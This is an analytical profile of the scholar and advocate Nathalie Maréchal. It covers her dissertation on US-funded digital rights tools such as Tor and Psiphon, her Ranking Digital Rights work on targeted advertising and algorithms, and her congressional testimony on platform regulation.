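# Nathalie Maréchal's career: from USC Annenberg to Ranking Digital Rights and the Center for Democracy and Technology

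## Who is Nathalie Maréchal, and what did the doctoral research at USC find?

Nathalie Maréchal is a communication scholar and policy advocate who studies how governments and technology companies control what people can read, write and keep private online. In her later work, she argues that many harms usually blamed on online content come from the way platforms make money. By May 2026, her Tech Policy Press contributor page listed her as managing policy director of the Institute for Information, the Internet and Democracy at Northeastern University.

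She spent most of her career before that at two organisations. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) is a research programme that scores technology companies on their published commitments to privacy and free expression. Rebecca MacKinnon, a former CNN bureau chief, founded it in 2013 at the think tank New America, and it has since become independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is a US nonprofit that has worked on civil rights and civil liberties in technology policy since 1994.

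| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 2013 | American University | BA in international studies; MA in international communication |
| 2013 to 2018 | University of Southern California (USC), Annenberg School | PhD in communication |
| Summer 2014 (one biography has 2013) | RDR | Summer fellow |
| February to September 2016 | RDR | Senior fellow in information controls |
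| October 2016 to July 2017 | RDR | Senior research fellow, part-time |
| From 2018 | RDR | Full-time staff: senior policy and partnerships manager, later policy director |
| After RDR | CDT | Co-director, Privacy and Data Project |
| By May 2026 | Northeastern University | Managing policy director |

The Knight First Amendment Institute's undated biography, *Nathalie Maréchal*, lists her CDT post without a start date. Sources disagree on the date of her first fellowship at Ranking Digital Rights (RDR). Her staff biography in RDR's *Our Team* dates her arrival to 2013, as a summer fellow during her doctorate, but she had not started the doctorate that summer. In her dissertation, *Use Signal, use Tor?* (2018), Maréchal places the fellowship in the summer of 2014, after her first year at USC, and recalls colleagues there arguing over a press controversy that broke that July. The 2014 date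 is almost certainly right, and the error may have arisen because MacKinnon founded RDR in 2013.

In 2011 Maréchal was writing a master's thesis on media coverage of WikiLeaks, the site that had published leaked US diplomatic cables, and she planned to study how institutions reacted to it for her doctorate at USC. She changed the subject in 2013, before she started, when Edward Snowden and the journalists working with him revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). During the summer at RDR, she found a narrower puzzle. The online publication Pando Daily had attacked Tor, an anonymity network, for taking US government money, and Maréchal noticed that some federal agencies were funding Tor while others were trying to defeat it. She wrote a seminar paper on that puzzle, which grew into her dissertation.

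Digital rights are human rights, chiefly privacy, free expression and access to information, as they apply to digital communication. In targeted advertising, a company chooses ads for each person using data about their behaviour, traits or inferred interests. Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's term for an economic system that turns records of human behaviour into predictions and sells them. Networked authoritarianism, a phrase Maréchal takes from MacKinnon, is rule that permits some online expression but uses surveillance and media control to keep dissent from gaining force.

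Maréchal thinks surveillance capitalism creates the conditions for networked authoritarianism. Companies track people to sell targeted advertising, and governments then take the data. One of her examples is that several of the NSA programmes Snowden exposed relied on user information that Google was moving unencrypted between its own data centres.

### Why governments go after the tools

The dissertation is a study in political economy, so it looks at how ownership, funding and power shape a technology. It covers what Maréchal calls digital rights technology, which means tools that protect privacy or give access to the open internet. She asks where the digital rights movement came from and where it is going. She also asks what the movement shares with the US government's Internet Freedom agenda (the policies and grants that promote an open internet abroad), what divides the two, and how people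 on each side manage the tension. Her third question is how the tools are changing global communication and the geopolitics of information.

Maréchal's argument relies on the idea of a "coordination good", which she borrows from the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs. A coordination good is something people use to win political power and that a government can restrict without doing much damage to the economy. Shutting off the internet would be ruinous for growth, but surveillance does little economic harm. Traders still email about purchases and farmers still check grain prices, but people think twice before organising a dissidents' reading group or a protest online. Encryption and anti-censorship tools restore the political usefulness that surveillance takes away, and a government that bans them expects little economic harm. Maréchal leaves open whether governments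 are right about this, since her account depends only on their believing it.

The restrictions have accumulated over time. Drawing on Ronald Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, Maréchal starts with crude website filtering and moves on to laws that make companies censor and monitor for the state, then to spyware and disinformation, and then to lobbying in international bodies for state control. She adds a practice described by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, flooding the public with false or distracting material so that dissidents go unheard. Most censoring governments combine these methods, and a tool that gets around website filtering does little to counter flooding.

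Maréchal had already applied this reasoning to a single state in a 2017 article on Russian internet policy, which she draws on in the dissertation. She argues that the Russian government treats information as a threat, while human rights law treats it as a right. The government groups internet governance, cybersecurity and media policy together as "information security", whereas Western ministries separate them. She therefore sees censorship at home and disinformation abroad as parts of one policy. In her account, the government also assumes that civil society cannot be independent, so activists must be serving some government and using human rights as a cover. The dissertation sets out to test this last assumption by examining American funding.

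### Seventy interviews and four tools

Maréchal collected her data between March 2015 and March 2018, with a few further visits before she submitted the manuscript. She conducted 70 formal interviews with developers, former staff, activists and the officials who fund them, and lists 15 conferences and gatherings where she took part as an observer. She found her first interviewees through project websites and her own contacts, then asked each of them for introductions. When she tried out the research plan at the Citizen Lab in July 2016, almost everyone objected to audio recording because voices are easy to recognise, so she typed near-verbatim notes and invited people to correct them.

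Maréchal's methods depended on her access to the people behind each tool. Psiphon's chief executive invited her to the company's Toronto office, where she spoke to about half the staff. She also spoke to more than 30 people about Tor. Those two chapters are therefore ethnographic, based on interviews and time spent with the people involved. She ran into members of the team behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app, at conferences, but found them very hard to interview. Telegram's developers avoid the movement's conferences and mailing lists altogether. For both apps she relied mainly on documents and press coverage, and for Telegram she also interviewed outside experts. Her findings about developers' motives are therefore much firmer for Psiphon and Tor.

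**Psiphon** gets people around national filters by sending their traffic through its own servers. It had 25 million active users in September 2017, most of whom paid nothing. Much of its income comes from public broadcasters such as the BBC World Service, Voice of America and Deutsche Welle, which sponsor connections in countries that block them. Users first see a page of the sponsor's news and can then visit any site. When protests spread in Iran at the turn of 2018 and the government tightened its censorship, downloads rose from at most 40,000 a day to 700,000. Iranian officials count such tools as part of a "cultural NATO" that wages a soft war on the Islamic Republic. Psiphon's staff told Maréchal that they provide access to information, to which everyone has a right. She concludes that the company is highly autonomous, within the limits set by its need for income.

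**Tor** passes web traffic through a chain of three relays, so that neither the website nor anyone watching the network can easily tell who is visiting what. The US Naval Research Laboratory developed the underlying method in the 1990s. Maréchal found that Tor was a badly run nonprofit rather than the front for the intelligence services that critics saw. Tor set up the Tor Solutions Corporation, a subsidiary that looks like a device for hiding money, because a government contract was open only to small businesses and a nonprofit does not count as one. She attributes the deeper trouble to what Karen Reilly, Tor's former director of development, called "programmer supremacy": computer scientists ran the organisation and undervalued every other skill. In Maréchal's account, that culture let the leadership ignore complaints of bullying and sexual misconduct against a prominent developer, who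 denied wrongdoing and left in 2016. The whole board resigned that July.

Signal's encryption protocol spread furthest through other companies' products. WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, adopted it, and by April 2016 the protocol was protecting billions of messages a day. Maréchal found that pragmatic deals with the US government and large technology companies made strong encryption commonplace. Yet some of those companies make money from data about their users. She suspects that they offer encryption partly to draw attention away from their continued tracking, but she had no primary sources on their motives and presents this as a hypothesis.

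Telegram, the comparison case, took no US government money. Its founder, the Russian entrepreneur Pavel Durov, funded it himself until early 2018, when investors put up $1.7 billion ahead of a planned cryptocurrency. Doing without government money did not make the company more open. It kept its server code closed, left end-to-end encryption off by default and published no figures on government requests to remove content. Maréchal concludes that Durov answers to nobody. But with only one such case, it is impossible to tell how much of this comes from the lack of grants and how much from Durov's libertarian politics.

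### Do activists on US grants keep their autonomy?

Maréchal's central claim is that digital rights activists use the system to advance their own aims and are not pawns of states or corporations.

Part of her evidence is that the State Department's human rights bureau and the Open Technology Fund, the two main channels for these grants, recruit from the movement itself. She calls such people "insurgent experts", a term Aaron Shaw coined for Brazilian activists who entered government to promote open-source software. Their influence is visible in at least one policy. At a series of meetings, human rights workers told developers that the tools were clumsy and assumed good English. Funders took up the complaint, and the State Department added ease of use and translation to its own guidance. Axel Bruns (2018) also records the idea in *Digital Rights and the Internet Freedom Agenda*, his notes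 on a conference talk Maréchal gave that October, where he describes the activists taking jobs in industry as well as government.

Maréchal also found evidence that government agencies disagreed about funding Tor. John Napier Tye, a former State Department official, told her that FBI and NSA officials had called several times to ask the department to stop funding it. He said he asked each caller to put the request in writing, and none did.

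The best test is a case where the funders' side and the developers wanted different things, as happened with Tor's onion services, which let people publish anonymously. Law enforcement officials object to these services far more than to the Tor browser, because they host drug markets and images of child abuse alongside whistleblowing sites. The State Department does not specifically fund onion services, but Tor's developers regard anonymous publishing as non-negotiable and have kept it.

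One version of the objection comes from Yasha Levine, the journalist behind much of the Pando Daily criticism, who holds that Tor serves American spies and that its promise of anonymity lures users into a trap. Maréchal answers this well. Anyone can inspect Tor's code, and many researchers have. The intermediaries that passed on grants usually existed for ordinary legal or administrative reasons, and she found no sign that Tor won its research grants for anything except research. She is less persuasive when she attributes the suspicions of Levine and Durov, both born in the Soviet Union, to a Russian way of seeing politics, since that might explain why they hold the view but does not show that it is wrong.

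The milder objection needs no secret backdoor. Whoever pays influences what gets built, and here the dissertation contains a good deal that helps the critics:

- Maréchal herself thinks it highly unlikely that Tor, Psiphon or Signal would exist, let alone have done so well, without US political and financial support.
- Tor's designers built it for anonymity. Its co-founder Roger Dingledine pitched it to the US agency for foreign broadcasting as a way round censorship, and that use went on to earn much of its grant income.
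- The State Department wanted usable software as well as research papers, so Tor's board chose an executive director with business experience to deliver it.
- Grants fixed the tasks in advance. Tor could not easily change course, and some features that users depended on had no money for upkeep.

Some insiders did not share the official view of their work either. One Psiphon developer described tools of this kind as 90 per cent about governments projecting power and 10 per cent about rights. A senior State Department official told Maréchal that the funding was "totally about regime change", though others with first-hand knowledge disagreed.

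The evidence supports a narrower claim than hers. The activists kept their own goals, and nobody has shown that a funder tampered with the code. But funders had a real say in which work came first and, at Tor, in what kind of person ran the organization. Much of the case also rests on how autonomous people feel, and someone can sincerely feel independent while spending the year on whatever the grant pays for.

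Maréchal describes herself as a member of the movement and uses the term "militant research" for work in which political and intellectual commitments coincide. She discloses her close ties to it. The Open Technology Fund, which supported both Tor and Signal, paid for her 2016 fellowship at RDR. MacKinnon, her supervisor there, had sat on Tor's first board, and at least one person agreed to an interview because MacKinnon vouched for Maréchal. The same fund helped pay for a later travel fellowship from the Internet Freedom Festival. Maréchal says this fellowship did not influence the research, but she acknowledges that her place in the movement affects her analysis.

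Disclosure helps, as does the Tor chapter, which is too critical of Tor to be advocacy. The difficulty is greatest with Psiphon, which would not say how much of its income came from each source. Maréchal judges that the company protects its independence well enough, but she relies partly on off-the-record information that readers have to take on trust. Her choice of cases also leans Western, as participants in the Toronto workshop told her, and she focuses more on developers and funders than on the people in Iran or China who use the tools.

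By the end of the dissertation, Maréchal's focus has shifted from governments to companies. She writes that since Snowden, the movement had mostly treated technology firms as instruments of the state, a view that fit an Internet Freedom agenda opposed to regulating them. Attacking surveillance capitalism would put activists in conflict with Silicon Valley and with part of the policy that funds their tools, but she thought they should do it anyway. Among the questions she left for future research was how the largest platforms could give up targeted advertising. She was working at RDR again by the time she finished the manuscript.

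## What did Maréchal's research at Ranking Digital Rights argue about platform business models?

Maréchal's early writing about RDR was much gentler on technology companies than the end of her dissertation. She first described the programme in *Ranking Digital Rights* (2015), an article for the *International Journal of Communication*. She wrote that newspaper editors and broadcasters, despite their prejudices, had broadly believed in a free press that informed the public. The internet companies that replaced them as gatekeepers, she argued, were guided by technical efficiency and profit, and their managers had no preparation for the role. RDR's rankings were meant to expose this.

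RDR turned the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which gave companies as well as states a general responsibility to respect rights, into detailed criteria. It did not plan to sue anyone or push directly for new laws. Maréchal thought global capitalism perpetuated inequality, but she presented RDR as a pragmatic project that would pursue the easy improvements that helped the most people, without trying to change the system.

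The plan relied on embarrassment and competition. A company with a low score would get bad press and a list of things to fix before the next ranking. Customers and investors could compare it with its rivals, campaigners could use an unflattering comparison in negotiations, and lawmakers would see which of their laws were holding national companies back. Maréchal had little evidence that rankings work and listed the question as a topic for future research. Her best evidence was that large foundations kept funding them, which shows only that the foundations believe in them.

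After her summer at RDR, she held two more fellowships there in 2016 and 2017. RDR credits her with three projects from her years as a doctoral student. She led the work on assessing mobile ecosystems, meaning a phone's operating system together with its app store. She helped develop the Digital Standard, a set of criteria for judging the privacy and security of consumer products, with the US product-testing organisation Consumer Reports. She also led a small team that adapted RDR's framework to national digital ID systems.

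### How the Index turns disclosures into a score

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) first published its Corporate Accountability Index in 2015. According to the *2020 RDR Index methodology*, the 2020 edition had 58 indicators in three categories: governance, freedom of expression and information, and privacy. Each indicator is a series of questions, called elements, which researchers try to answer using what the company has published. Full disclosure earns 100 points and partial disclosure 50. A company gets no points if it publishes a "no" or if the researchers find no answer. Questions that do not apply are left out of the average.

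Ranking Digital Rights' indicator *F3(c). Advertising targeting rules and enforcement* shows how this works. The questions below come from the indicator, but the company and its results are invented.

| What the company should disclose | Researchers find | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it lets third parties target its users with ads | Full disclosure | 100 |
| Which kinds of targeting it forbids | Partial disclosure | 50 |
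| That advertisers may not target specific individuals | Nothing | 0 |
| That human reviewers check audience categories generated by algorithm before anyone uses them | Nothing | 0 |
| How it finds ads or accounts that break the rules | Partial disclosure | 50 |

The company scores 200 points over five questions, an average of 40. If it did not generate audience categories by algorithm, the fourth question would be excluded, and the same 200 points over four questions would average 50.

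On the first question, a company earns all 100 points by clearly stating that it lets advertisers target its users. To earn points on the third, it must commit to not letting advertisers target specific individuals, so a company that openly allows this gets the same zero as one that says nothing. Neither question measures what the company does in practice, so a high score shows that a company has published good rules but not that it follows them. RDR also makes no allowance for national law, so a company can lose points for not disclosing information that its government forbids it to disclose.

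### Adding targeted advertising and algorithms

Until 2020, the Index had no indicators specifically on targeted advertising. Maréchal returned as full-time staff after her doctorate in 2018 to lead the work of expanding the methodology to cover companies' business models.

In February 2019, Ranking Digital Rights put three documents on targeted advertising out for consultation. The first gave a rationale, the second, *Human Rights Risk Scenarios* (2019), listed ways in which targeted advertising could violate people's rights, and the third drew on those scenarios to set out company practices that might prevent such violations. These practices became questions for the Index. In *Talking with Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights* (2019), an interview for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Maréchal explained that the draft indicators published that October called on companies to set out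 their rules on what ads may contain and, separately, on how advertisers may target them.

RDR then tested the drafts in a pilot study. In its March report on the pilot, Ranking Digital Rights (2020) identified three subjects as the most challenging: how companies develop and use algorithms, their policies on bots, and access to data about ad targeting. RDR published the final version, the *2020 RDR Index Methodology* (Ranking Digital Rights, 2020), in June. In it, RDR thanks more than 100 outside stakeholders for comments and credits a research team of seven, including Maréchal.

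The 2020 Index covered 26 companies. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive summary* reports that Twitter ranked first among digital platforms and the Spanish company Telefónica first among telecoms operators. Amazon, ranked for the first time, came last among the platforms with 20 points out of 100, five fewer than the Chinese retailer Alibaba. The new questions on algorithms and advertising lowered many companies' scores by about five points. No social media service adequately explained how it recommends and amplifies posts or ads. Only Telefónica and Vodafone had published a commitment to respect human rights when developing and using algorithms, and none of the 26 companies disclosed that it had assessed the risks its targeted advertising posed to privacy or free expression.

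Comparisons with earlier years need care because the test had become harder. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google (part of Alphabet)* lists Google at 61 points in 2019 and 48 in 2020. Some of that drop must come from the harder questions, but Google and AT&T were also the only companies that did not beat their 2019 scores on comparable indicators.

The results partly bear out the plan Maréchal described in 2015. That year, no company in the Index published data on the posts and accounts it removed for breaking its own rules; by 2020, seven did. Rankings may have helped, but so did regulation. RDR thinks Alibaba probably ranked above Amazon because China had tightened its rules on personal data. The gains have also proved fragile. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025), the first assessment of the big platforms in three years, found companies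 stagnating on human rights and in some cases retreating from transparency altogether.

In the executive summary, RDR goes beyond the scores by blaming platforms' algorithms for driving a flood of harmful content. Researchers can establish from published policies that Facebook does not explain its ranking system, but not how that system affects its users. RDR based its claim about the algorithms' effects on an argument Maréchal had been making since 2018.

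### From selling ads to harming democracy

Maréchal set out the business-model argument in November 2018 in an essay for Motherboard, the technology section of Vice. The argument holds that disinformation and hate speech spread on platforms largely because the platforms profit from targeted advertising and engagement. In *Targeted Advertising Is Ruining the Internet and Breaking the World*, she describes a strategy that Google pioneered and Facebook and others copied:

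1. Gain users as fast as possible without worrying about revenue.
2. Collect as much data about them as possible.
3. Analyse the data to show each person ads that fit their demographics and interests.
4. Profit.

When someone opens a web page with space for an ad, an advertising network such as Google's DoubleClick calculates which of several ads that person is most likely to click on. Every extra fact about the person improves the guess a little, so the network always has a reason to collect more. Tim Libert, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Maréchal that 91 per cent of the million most popular websites track their visitors. Users can turn off targeted ads on Google and Facebook, but not the tracking.

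The same companies need people to stay on the platform because more time there means more data and more ads. Their algorithms therefore favour what is popular over what is good. Newspapers also relied on advertising, Maréchal writes, but their code of ethics was supposed to keep the sales department out of editorial decisions. Internet companies took over the newspapers' source of income without adopting that rule.

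She then argues that individuals lose privacy to companies and governments, a harm her dissertation had already described. Targeting also harms groups by automating discrimination and making it look impartial, for example when an algorithm offers different people different prices.

Maréchal argues that platforms' business models harm democracy in several ways. Advertising money moves from news organisations to platforms, and the surviving news organisations chase page views. Political advertisers and propagandists can divide the public into small audiences and tell each a different story, until people no longer share a common picture of events. She concludes that the resulting media system favours authoritarian populists, and names Rodrigo Duterte, Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro.

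Her interviewees disagreed about the remedy. Zuboff said that surveillance capitalism had already spread far beyond advertising. Dipayan Ghosh, a former Facebook policy adviser, hoped to keep targeted ads for fashion houses and basketball leagues while shutting out Russian propagandists. Maréchal thinks the companies should either show that they can prevent the worst harms or find another source of income.

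### Reach over speech

In March 2020 Maréchal, by then a senior policy analyst at RDR, and the journalist Ellery Roberts Biddle turned the essay into a policy argument in their report *It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model*. American politicians of both parties wanted platforms to remove more harmful posts, and some proposed to amend or repeal Section 230, the US law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. RDR said in its announcement of the report, *Policymakers must focus on surveillance-based business models* (2020), that such proposals leave the underlying cause untouched.

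Maréchal and Biddle distinguish between two types of algorithm. Content-shaping algorithms select what each user sees, including ads, by predicting what that user will engage with. Content moderation algorithms help find and remove material that breaks the company's rules. If someone posts the wrong date for an election, a content-shaping algorithm may show the post to thousands of people who are likely to share it, and a moderation algorithm may or may not catch it afterwards. Politicians were arguing almost entirely about moderation.

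The report argues against relying on removal because moderation software cannot understand context or intent. If the law makes companies take down more posts faster, they will also take down the wrong ones. In the sequel, *Getting to the Source of Infodemics*, published that May, Maréchal, MacKinnon and Dheere note that activists and journalists already have posts wrongly removed. Maréchal and Biddle accept that some moderation is necessary, but they expect more from changing how posts and ads spread. Ranking Digital Rights describes this as a focus on "reach rather than speech", meaning that people may still post falsehoods but the platform should stop finding an audience for them.

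The Benton Institute's *It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model* puts transparency first. Among other things, it recommends that companies explain what their content-shaping algorithms are for and which variables influence them, and that they let users decide whether and how algorithms shape what they see.

The preference for restricting reach rather than speech is sound up to a point. If a rule requires a platform to limit the spread of hateful posts, someone must still decide which posts are hateful, and software that misclassifies posts for deletion will also misclassify them for demotion. The approach is much stronger when the rule does not depend on content, for example when it limits the personal data that a ranking system may use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, the lawyer Daphne Keller likewise thinks that laws grounded in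 privacy may help against the amplification of harmful material.

Maréchal and Biddle name a root cause while also saying that the public knows very little about how these algorithms work. They are right to want that information, but without it, anyone should be cautious about saying what the root cause is.

### Does the evidence support the causal claim?

The companies did not discuss the causal claim. Facebook (2020) replied on 1 April that it had appointed a human rights director, was creating an independent Oversight Board, and had removed thousands of targeting categories that might relate to protected characteristics such as race. It also said it had changed its News Feed in 2018 to favour "authentic engagement". Google (2020) sent a list of links to its policies on 10 April. Twitter did not respond, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech companies' surveillance-based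 business models raise human rights concerns & threaten democracy* (2020).

Facebook's answer supports Maréchal's argument more than its own defense, because by deleting thousands of categories that might correlate with protected characteristics, the company accepted that its targeting tools could be used to discriminate. Keller makes the general point that a housing ad with harmless content can still do harm depending on who is chosen to see it. The claims about individuals and groups are the best supported part of Maréchal's argument, and they do not depend on whether anyone's political views change.

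The claims about democracy are harder to establish. Maréchal concedes in the Motherboard essay that it is almost impossible to know how the advertising system works in a particular instance, and compares this to the difficulty of blaming climate change for a particular hurricane. Overall, she writes, the connection is "clear and undeniable". The comparison makes her evidence seem stronger than it is, because climate scientists can measure the overall effect using long temperature records and physical models, while the essay relies on interviews with experts and a list of elections that went badly. One of its examples even counts against her argument, because Maréchal traces the populists' techniques back to Barack Obama's 2008 campaign.

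Later research supports the claim that ranking for engagement spreads divisive material. In an essay in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Essays and Scholarship*, Smitha Milli and colleagues conclude that engagement-based algorithms often amplify divisive content and fail to give users what they prefer. The second finding counters the defence that platforms merely show people what they want. However, a post can reach more people without changing what they believe.

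In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes platforms as complex systems whose effects come from both their design and their users' behaviour. For instance, US politicians became less civil online because they learned that rude posts got more attention. The design rewarded rudeness, but politicians chose to write those posts and readers chose to pay attention to them. "Root cause" is therefore too strong a description of the business model, though it is still a cause that companies and lawmakers can address.

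The effect on journalism has better support. Shen (2025) compared the print and online headlines of major US newspapers and found the online ones more ideologically slanted and more emotional. When Facebook announced a major change to its algorithm, the slant of the online headlines immediately moved towards that of the print headlines. The timing suggests that newsrooms had been writing for the algorithm, much as Maréchal said. Shen also found that readers value like-minded content, so part of the demand for slant comes from the audience. The study measures what newspapers publish but not what their readers come to think.

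The weakest part of Maréchal's argument is the claim about political advertising. Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied ads on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election, and conclude in a research brief for the Cato Institute that the ads had at most a minimal effect on political outcomes. An extra $1,000 of spending brought a party no more than 30 net votes, including no more than 8.7 from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Earlier research estimated 6 votes per $1,000 for television. The Facebook and Instagram ads could still matter in a very close race, but the study found no sign of the near-surgical power that Maréchal ascribes to targeted campaigns, and its results make it hard to believe that such ads put populists in office. The study covers only paid political ads in one American election, so it doesn't settle what unpaid posts do or what happens in countries with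 weaker news media.

Some official bodies have agreed with Maréchal about unpaid posts. Amnesty International cites a July 2025 UK parliamentary report that found social media business models had encouraged the spread of misinformation after the murders in the English town of Southport, which were followed by riots. This is a political inquiry's judgement about incentives, and it is weaker evidence than a measurement of how far the falsehoods would have spread on a platform with a different source of income.

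Such a comparison would also help show how much of the trouble comes from *targeted* advertising in particular, which Maréchal's argument leaves unclear. By her account, platforms seek engagement both to collect more data and to show more ads. Only the need for data is specific to targeting. A platform that matched its ads to the content of the page, as newspapers did, would have far less reason to spy on its users, but it would still earn more the longer they stayed.

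## What did Maréchal ask of lawmakers and companies?

In May 2020, Maréchal wanted Congress to stop platforms from targeting ads at people without their consent. Two years later, she wanted Congress to ban targeted ads altogether.

Over the same period, her work at RDR moved from research towards advocacy. She was a senior policy analyst in March 2020 and a senior policy and partnerships manager when she testified to Congress on 9 December 2021, so she became policy director after that. Her RDR staff biography as director does not date the promotion or describe the job. It also mentions testimony to the US International Trade Commission, without a date or subject.

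### Three remedies for Congress

*Getting to the Source of Infodemics*, which Maréchal wrote with MacKinnon and Dheere, came out on 27 May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It discusses an ad for a hat that supposedly blocked mobile phone radiation. Aaron Sankin, a journalist at The Markup, saw the ad on Facebook that April and found that Facebook had classed him among 78 million people interested in "pseudoscience". The hat company's chief executive said his team had not chosen that category, so Facebook's software had probably matched the ad to the audience automatically. Maréchal and her colleagues point out that software able to do this could have sent the ad to a human reviewer instead.

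Maréchal and her co-authors first proposed a public record of online advertising. The Honest Ads Act, a bill first introduced in 2017, would have made platforms publish who paid for each political ad, what it cost and whom it targeted. They wanted Congress to pass the bill and then extend it to every ad. Facebook's own library of political ads left out the targeting and relied on advertisers to declare themselves political. A complete record would let regulators and researchers look for ads that broke civil rights law or the platform's own rules.

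A test by Kaveh Waddell of Consumer Reports showed the need for outside checks. Waddell submitted ads to Facebook that called the coronavirus a hoax and recommended small daily doses of bleach. Facebook approved them all, and Waddell withdrew them before they ran. A public database would not have blocked those ads, but it would have helped outsiders find them afterwards. This remedy therefore works only if someone checks the database and a regulator acts on what they find.

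Maréchal and her co-authors expected more from a federal privacy law, which would limit companies to the data they need to provide their service. Advertising would not count as part of the service, because users would get the same benefit if the company made its money another way. Targeting would be off until a user turned it on, and nobody could consent to discriminatory ads. Advertisers could no longer use third-party data to target specific individuals. With less data, platforms would be less able to pick out the people most likely to believe a falsehood, so it would reach fewer of them.

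Maréchal and her co-authors asked for a well-funded regulator to enforce such a law and for individuals' right to sue, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had been weakly enforced. In the two years after it took effect, regulators fined only one technology giant, Google, which paid 50 million euros, or about a tenth of its daily sales.

The third remedy was to give shareholders more power. In 2019, 68 per cent of Facebook's ordinary shareholders voted to replace Mark Zuckerberg as chairman of the board with an independent director. The proposal failed with about 20 per cent of the total vote because Zuckerberg and other insiders held shares carrying ten votes each. The report recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, phase out such dual-class shares. It also recommended that Congress make companies assess their effects on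 human rights and disclose how much they earn from targeted ads. Facebook got 98.5 per cent of its 2019 revenue from advertising but did not disclose how much of that came from targeting.

Shareholders were already filing more resolutions on internet users' rights at companies in the RDR Index, up from two in 2015 to 12 in 2019, and some cited RDR's data. But the investors who wanted to remove Zuckerberg as chair complained of rising risks and costs to shareholders. Stronger shareholder rights should offer much less protection against profitable harms than against harms that also threaten profits.

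Because Congress was not going to act before the November 2020 election, Ranking Digital Rights' *To stem misinformation online, Congress must address targeted advertising* (2020) also called on Facebook, Google and Twitter to curtail political ad targeting until the vote. Facebook had the most to change because it still let campaigns upload lists of named people, find others who resembled them, or choose an audience by interests and inferred politics. Twitter and Google had stopped political advertisers from doing this.

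### The argument with Fukuyama

In a 2021 academic debate, Maréchal argued for regulating ads. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had proposed "middleware" in the April issue of the *Journal of Democracy*. Under this plan, the big platforms would hand moderation of political content to competing outside companies, so that no single platform had so much power over political speech.

Maréchal replied to the Stanford group's middleware proposal in "Fixing the Business Model". According to Tech Policy Press' *scholars reckon with democracy and social media*, she shared much of Fukuyama's diagnosis but objected that he dealt only with users' posts and ignored how platforms moderate and target ads. The Stanford group answered in the July issue with *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), which grouped her with other critics who thought middleware would not stem toxic content and might make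 it worse.

The two sides were trying to solve different problems. Middleware spreads out the power to decide what people see, and it could succeed at that even if the amount of toxic content stayed the same. Fukuyama has kept to this view, writing in *Why Middleware Is the Only Solution to Platform Power* (2023) that neither the platforms nor the state can be relied on to regulate content.

Maréchal's objection to middleware is strongest on how it would be funded. Daphne Keller, who supports middleware, listed four unsolved problems in her own contribution to *The Future of Platform Power*, including how everyone would get paid and what would happen to data about users' friends. If middleware companies made their money from targeted ads, they would have the same reasons as Facebook to collect data and hold attention. They would also need a copy of information that Maréchal wanted fewer companies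 to have. She, Fukuyama and Keller discussed the idea again that October at an event that Hendrix (2021) recorded in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*.

### Testimony to the House

On 9 December 2021 Maréchal testified by video link to the House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce. She made three requests in her statement, *Written Testimony of Nathalie Maréchal* (2021):

- Congress should apply the principles that govern offline advertising to online ads and pursue antitrust enforcement against the companies that dominate the market.
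- It should make platforms publish more about how they work and give independent researchers access to their data.
- It should encourage the SEC to hold large technology companies to the same laws as other public companies.

She was more specific on the last point than in 2020. She wanted the SEC to seek heavier penalties against companies that have dual-class shares or whose chief executive also chairs the board. Both arrangements are legal, but she reasoned that shareholders in such companies cannot discipline management themselves.

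The subcommittee was considering seven bills. The descriptions below come from the hearing record, *Holding Big Tech Accountable* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2024).

| Bill | What it would do | What Maréchal said |
|---|---|---|
| Social Media DATA Act | Open records of digital ads to researchers and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Backed it as a necessary first step |
| FTC Whistleblower Act | Protect and reward people who report wrongdoing to the FTC | Backed it |
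| DETOUR Act | Stop large platforms from tricking users into choices | Said refusing data collection should be as easy as accepting it |
| Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act | Ban discriminatory algorithms | General support |
| KIDS Act | Ban designs that exploit children | General support |
| TELL Act | Tell users if a company stores their data in China | General support |
| Internet Application I.D. Act | Make apps disclose Chinese location or state ownership | General support |

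Maréchal told Representative Lori Trahan that the Social Media DATA Act should cover all ads, because even ads that few people would call political, such as those for housing, can discriminate. She argued that researchers need to know both whom the advertiser wanted to reach and who saw the ad. If the two groups differ, either the platform has charged for something it did not deliver or its software has narrowed the audience further, perhaps in a discriminatory way.

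Maréchal pointed to the whistleblower Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had just made internal documents public. Haugen had legal protection for going to the SEC, so many of her disclosures concerned matters the SEC regulates. Maréchal was confident that similar protection for going to the FTC would have led to more disclosures.

Republicans on the panel mostly objected to the order of legislation. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Republican on the full committee, wanted a national privacy law first, arguing that separate bills would create conflicting rules that only large companies could handle. Jessica Rich, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, agreed that separate laws were worst for small companies. When asked, Maréchal said she would support a single national standard if it was strong and properly enforced.

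She disagreed more sharply with other witnesses about Section 230. Jonathan Greenblatt of the Anti-Defamation League wanted Congress to change the law so that platforms could be sued like other media companies. Maréchal argued in her written statement that such a reform would help people sue only over content that was already illegal. Much hate speech, false claims about candidates and bad health advice are legal in the United States, so the reform would not cover most of what worried the committee.

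The dispute was sharpest when Representative Tony Cárdenas held up Snapchat's 27 pages of terms. Rick Lane, a technology consultant and child safety advocate, said this was why Section 230 needed reform, since lawsuits could uncover whether a company had broken its own terms. Maréchal interrupted to say that Section 230 had "absolutely nothing to do with this" and that the issue was privacy. She was right about Snapchat, because Cárdenas was complaining about what the terms allowed. Lane's wider point still has merit, since a lawsuit can bring out internal documents without a whistleblower.

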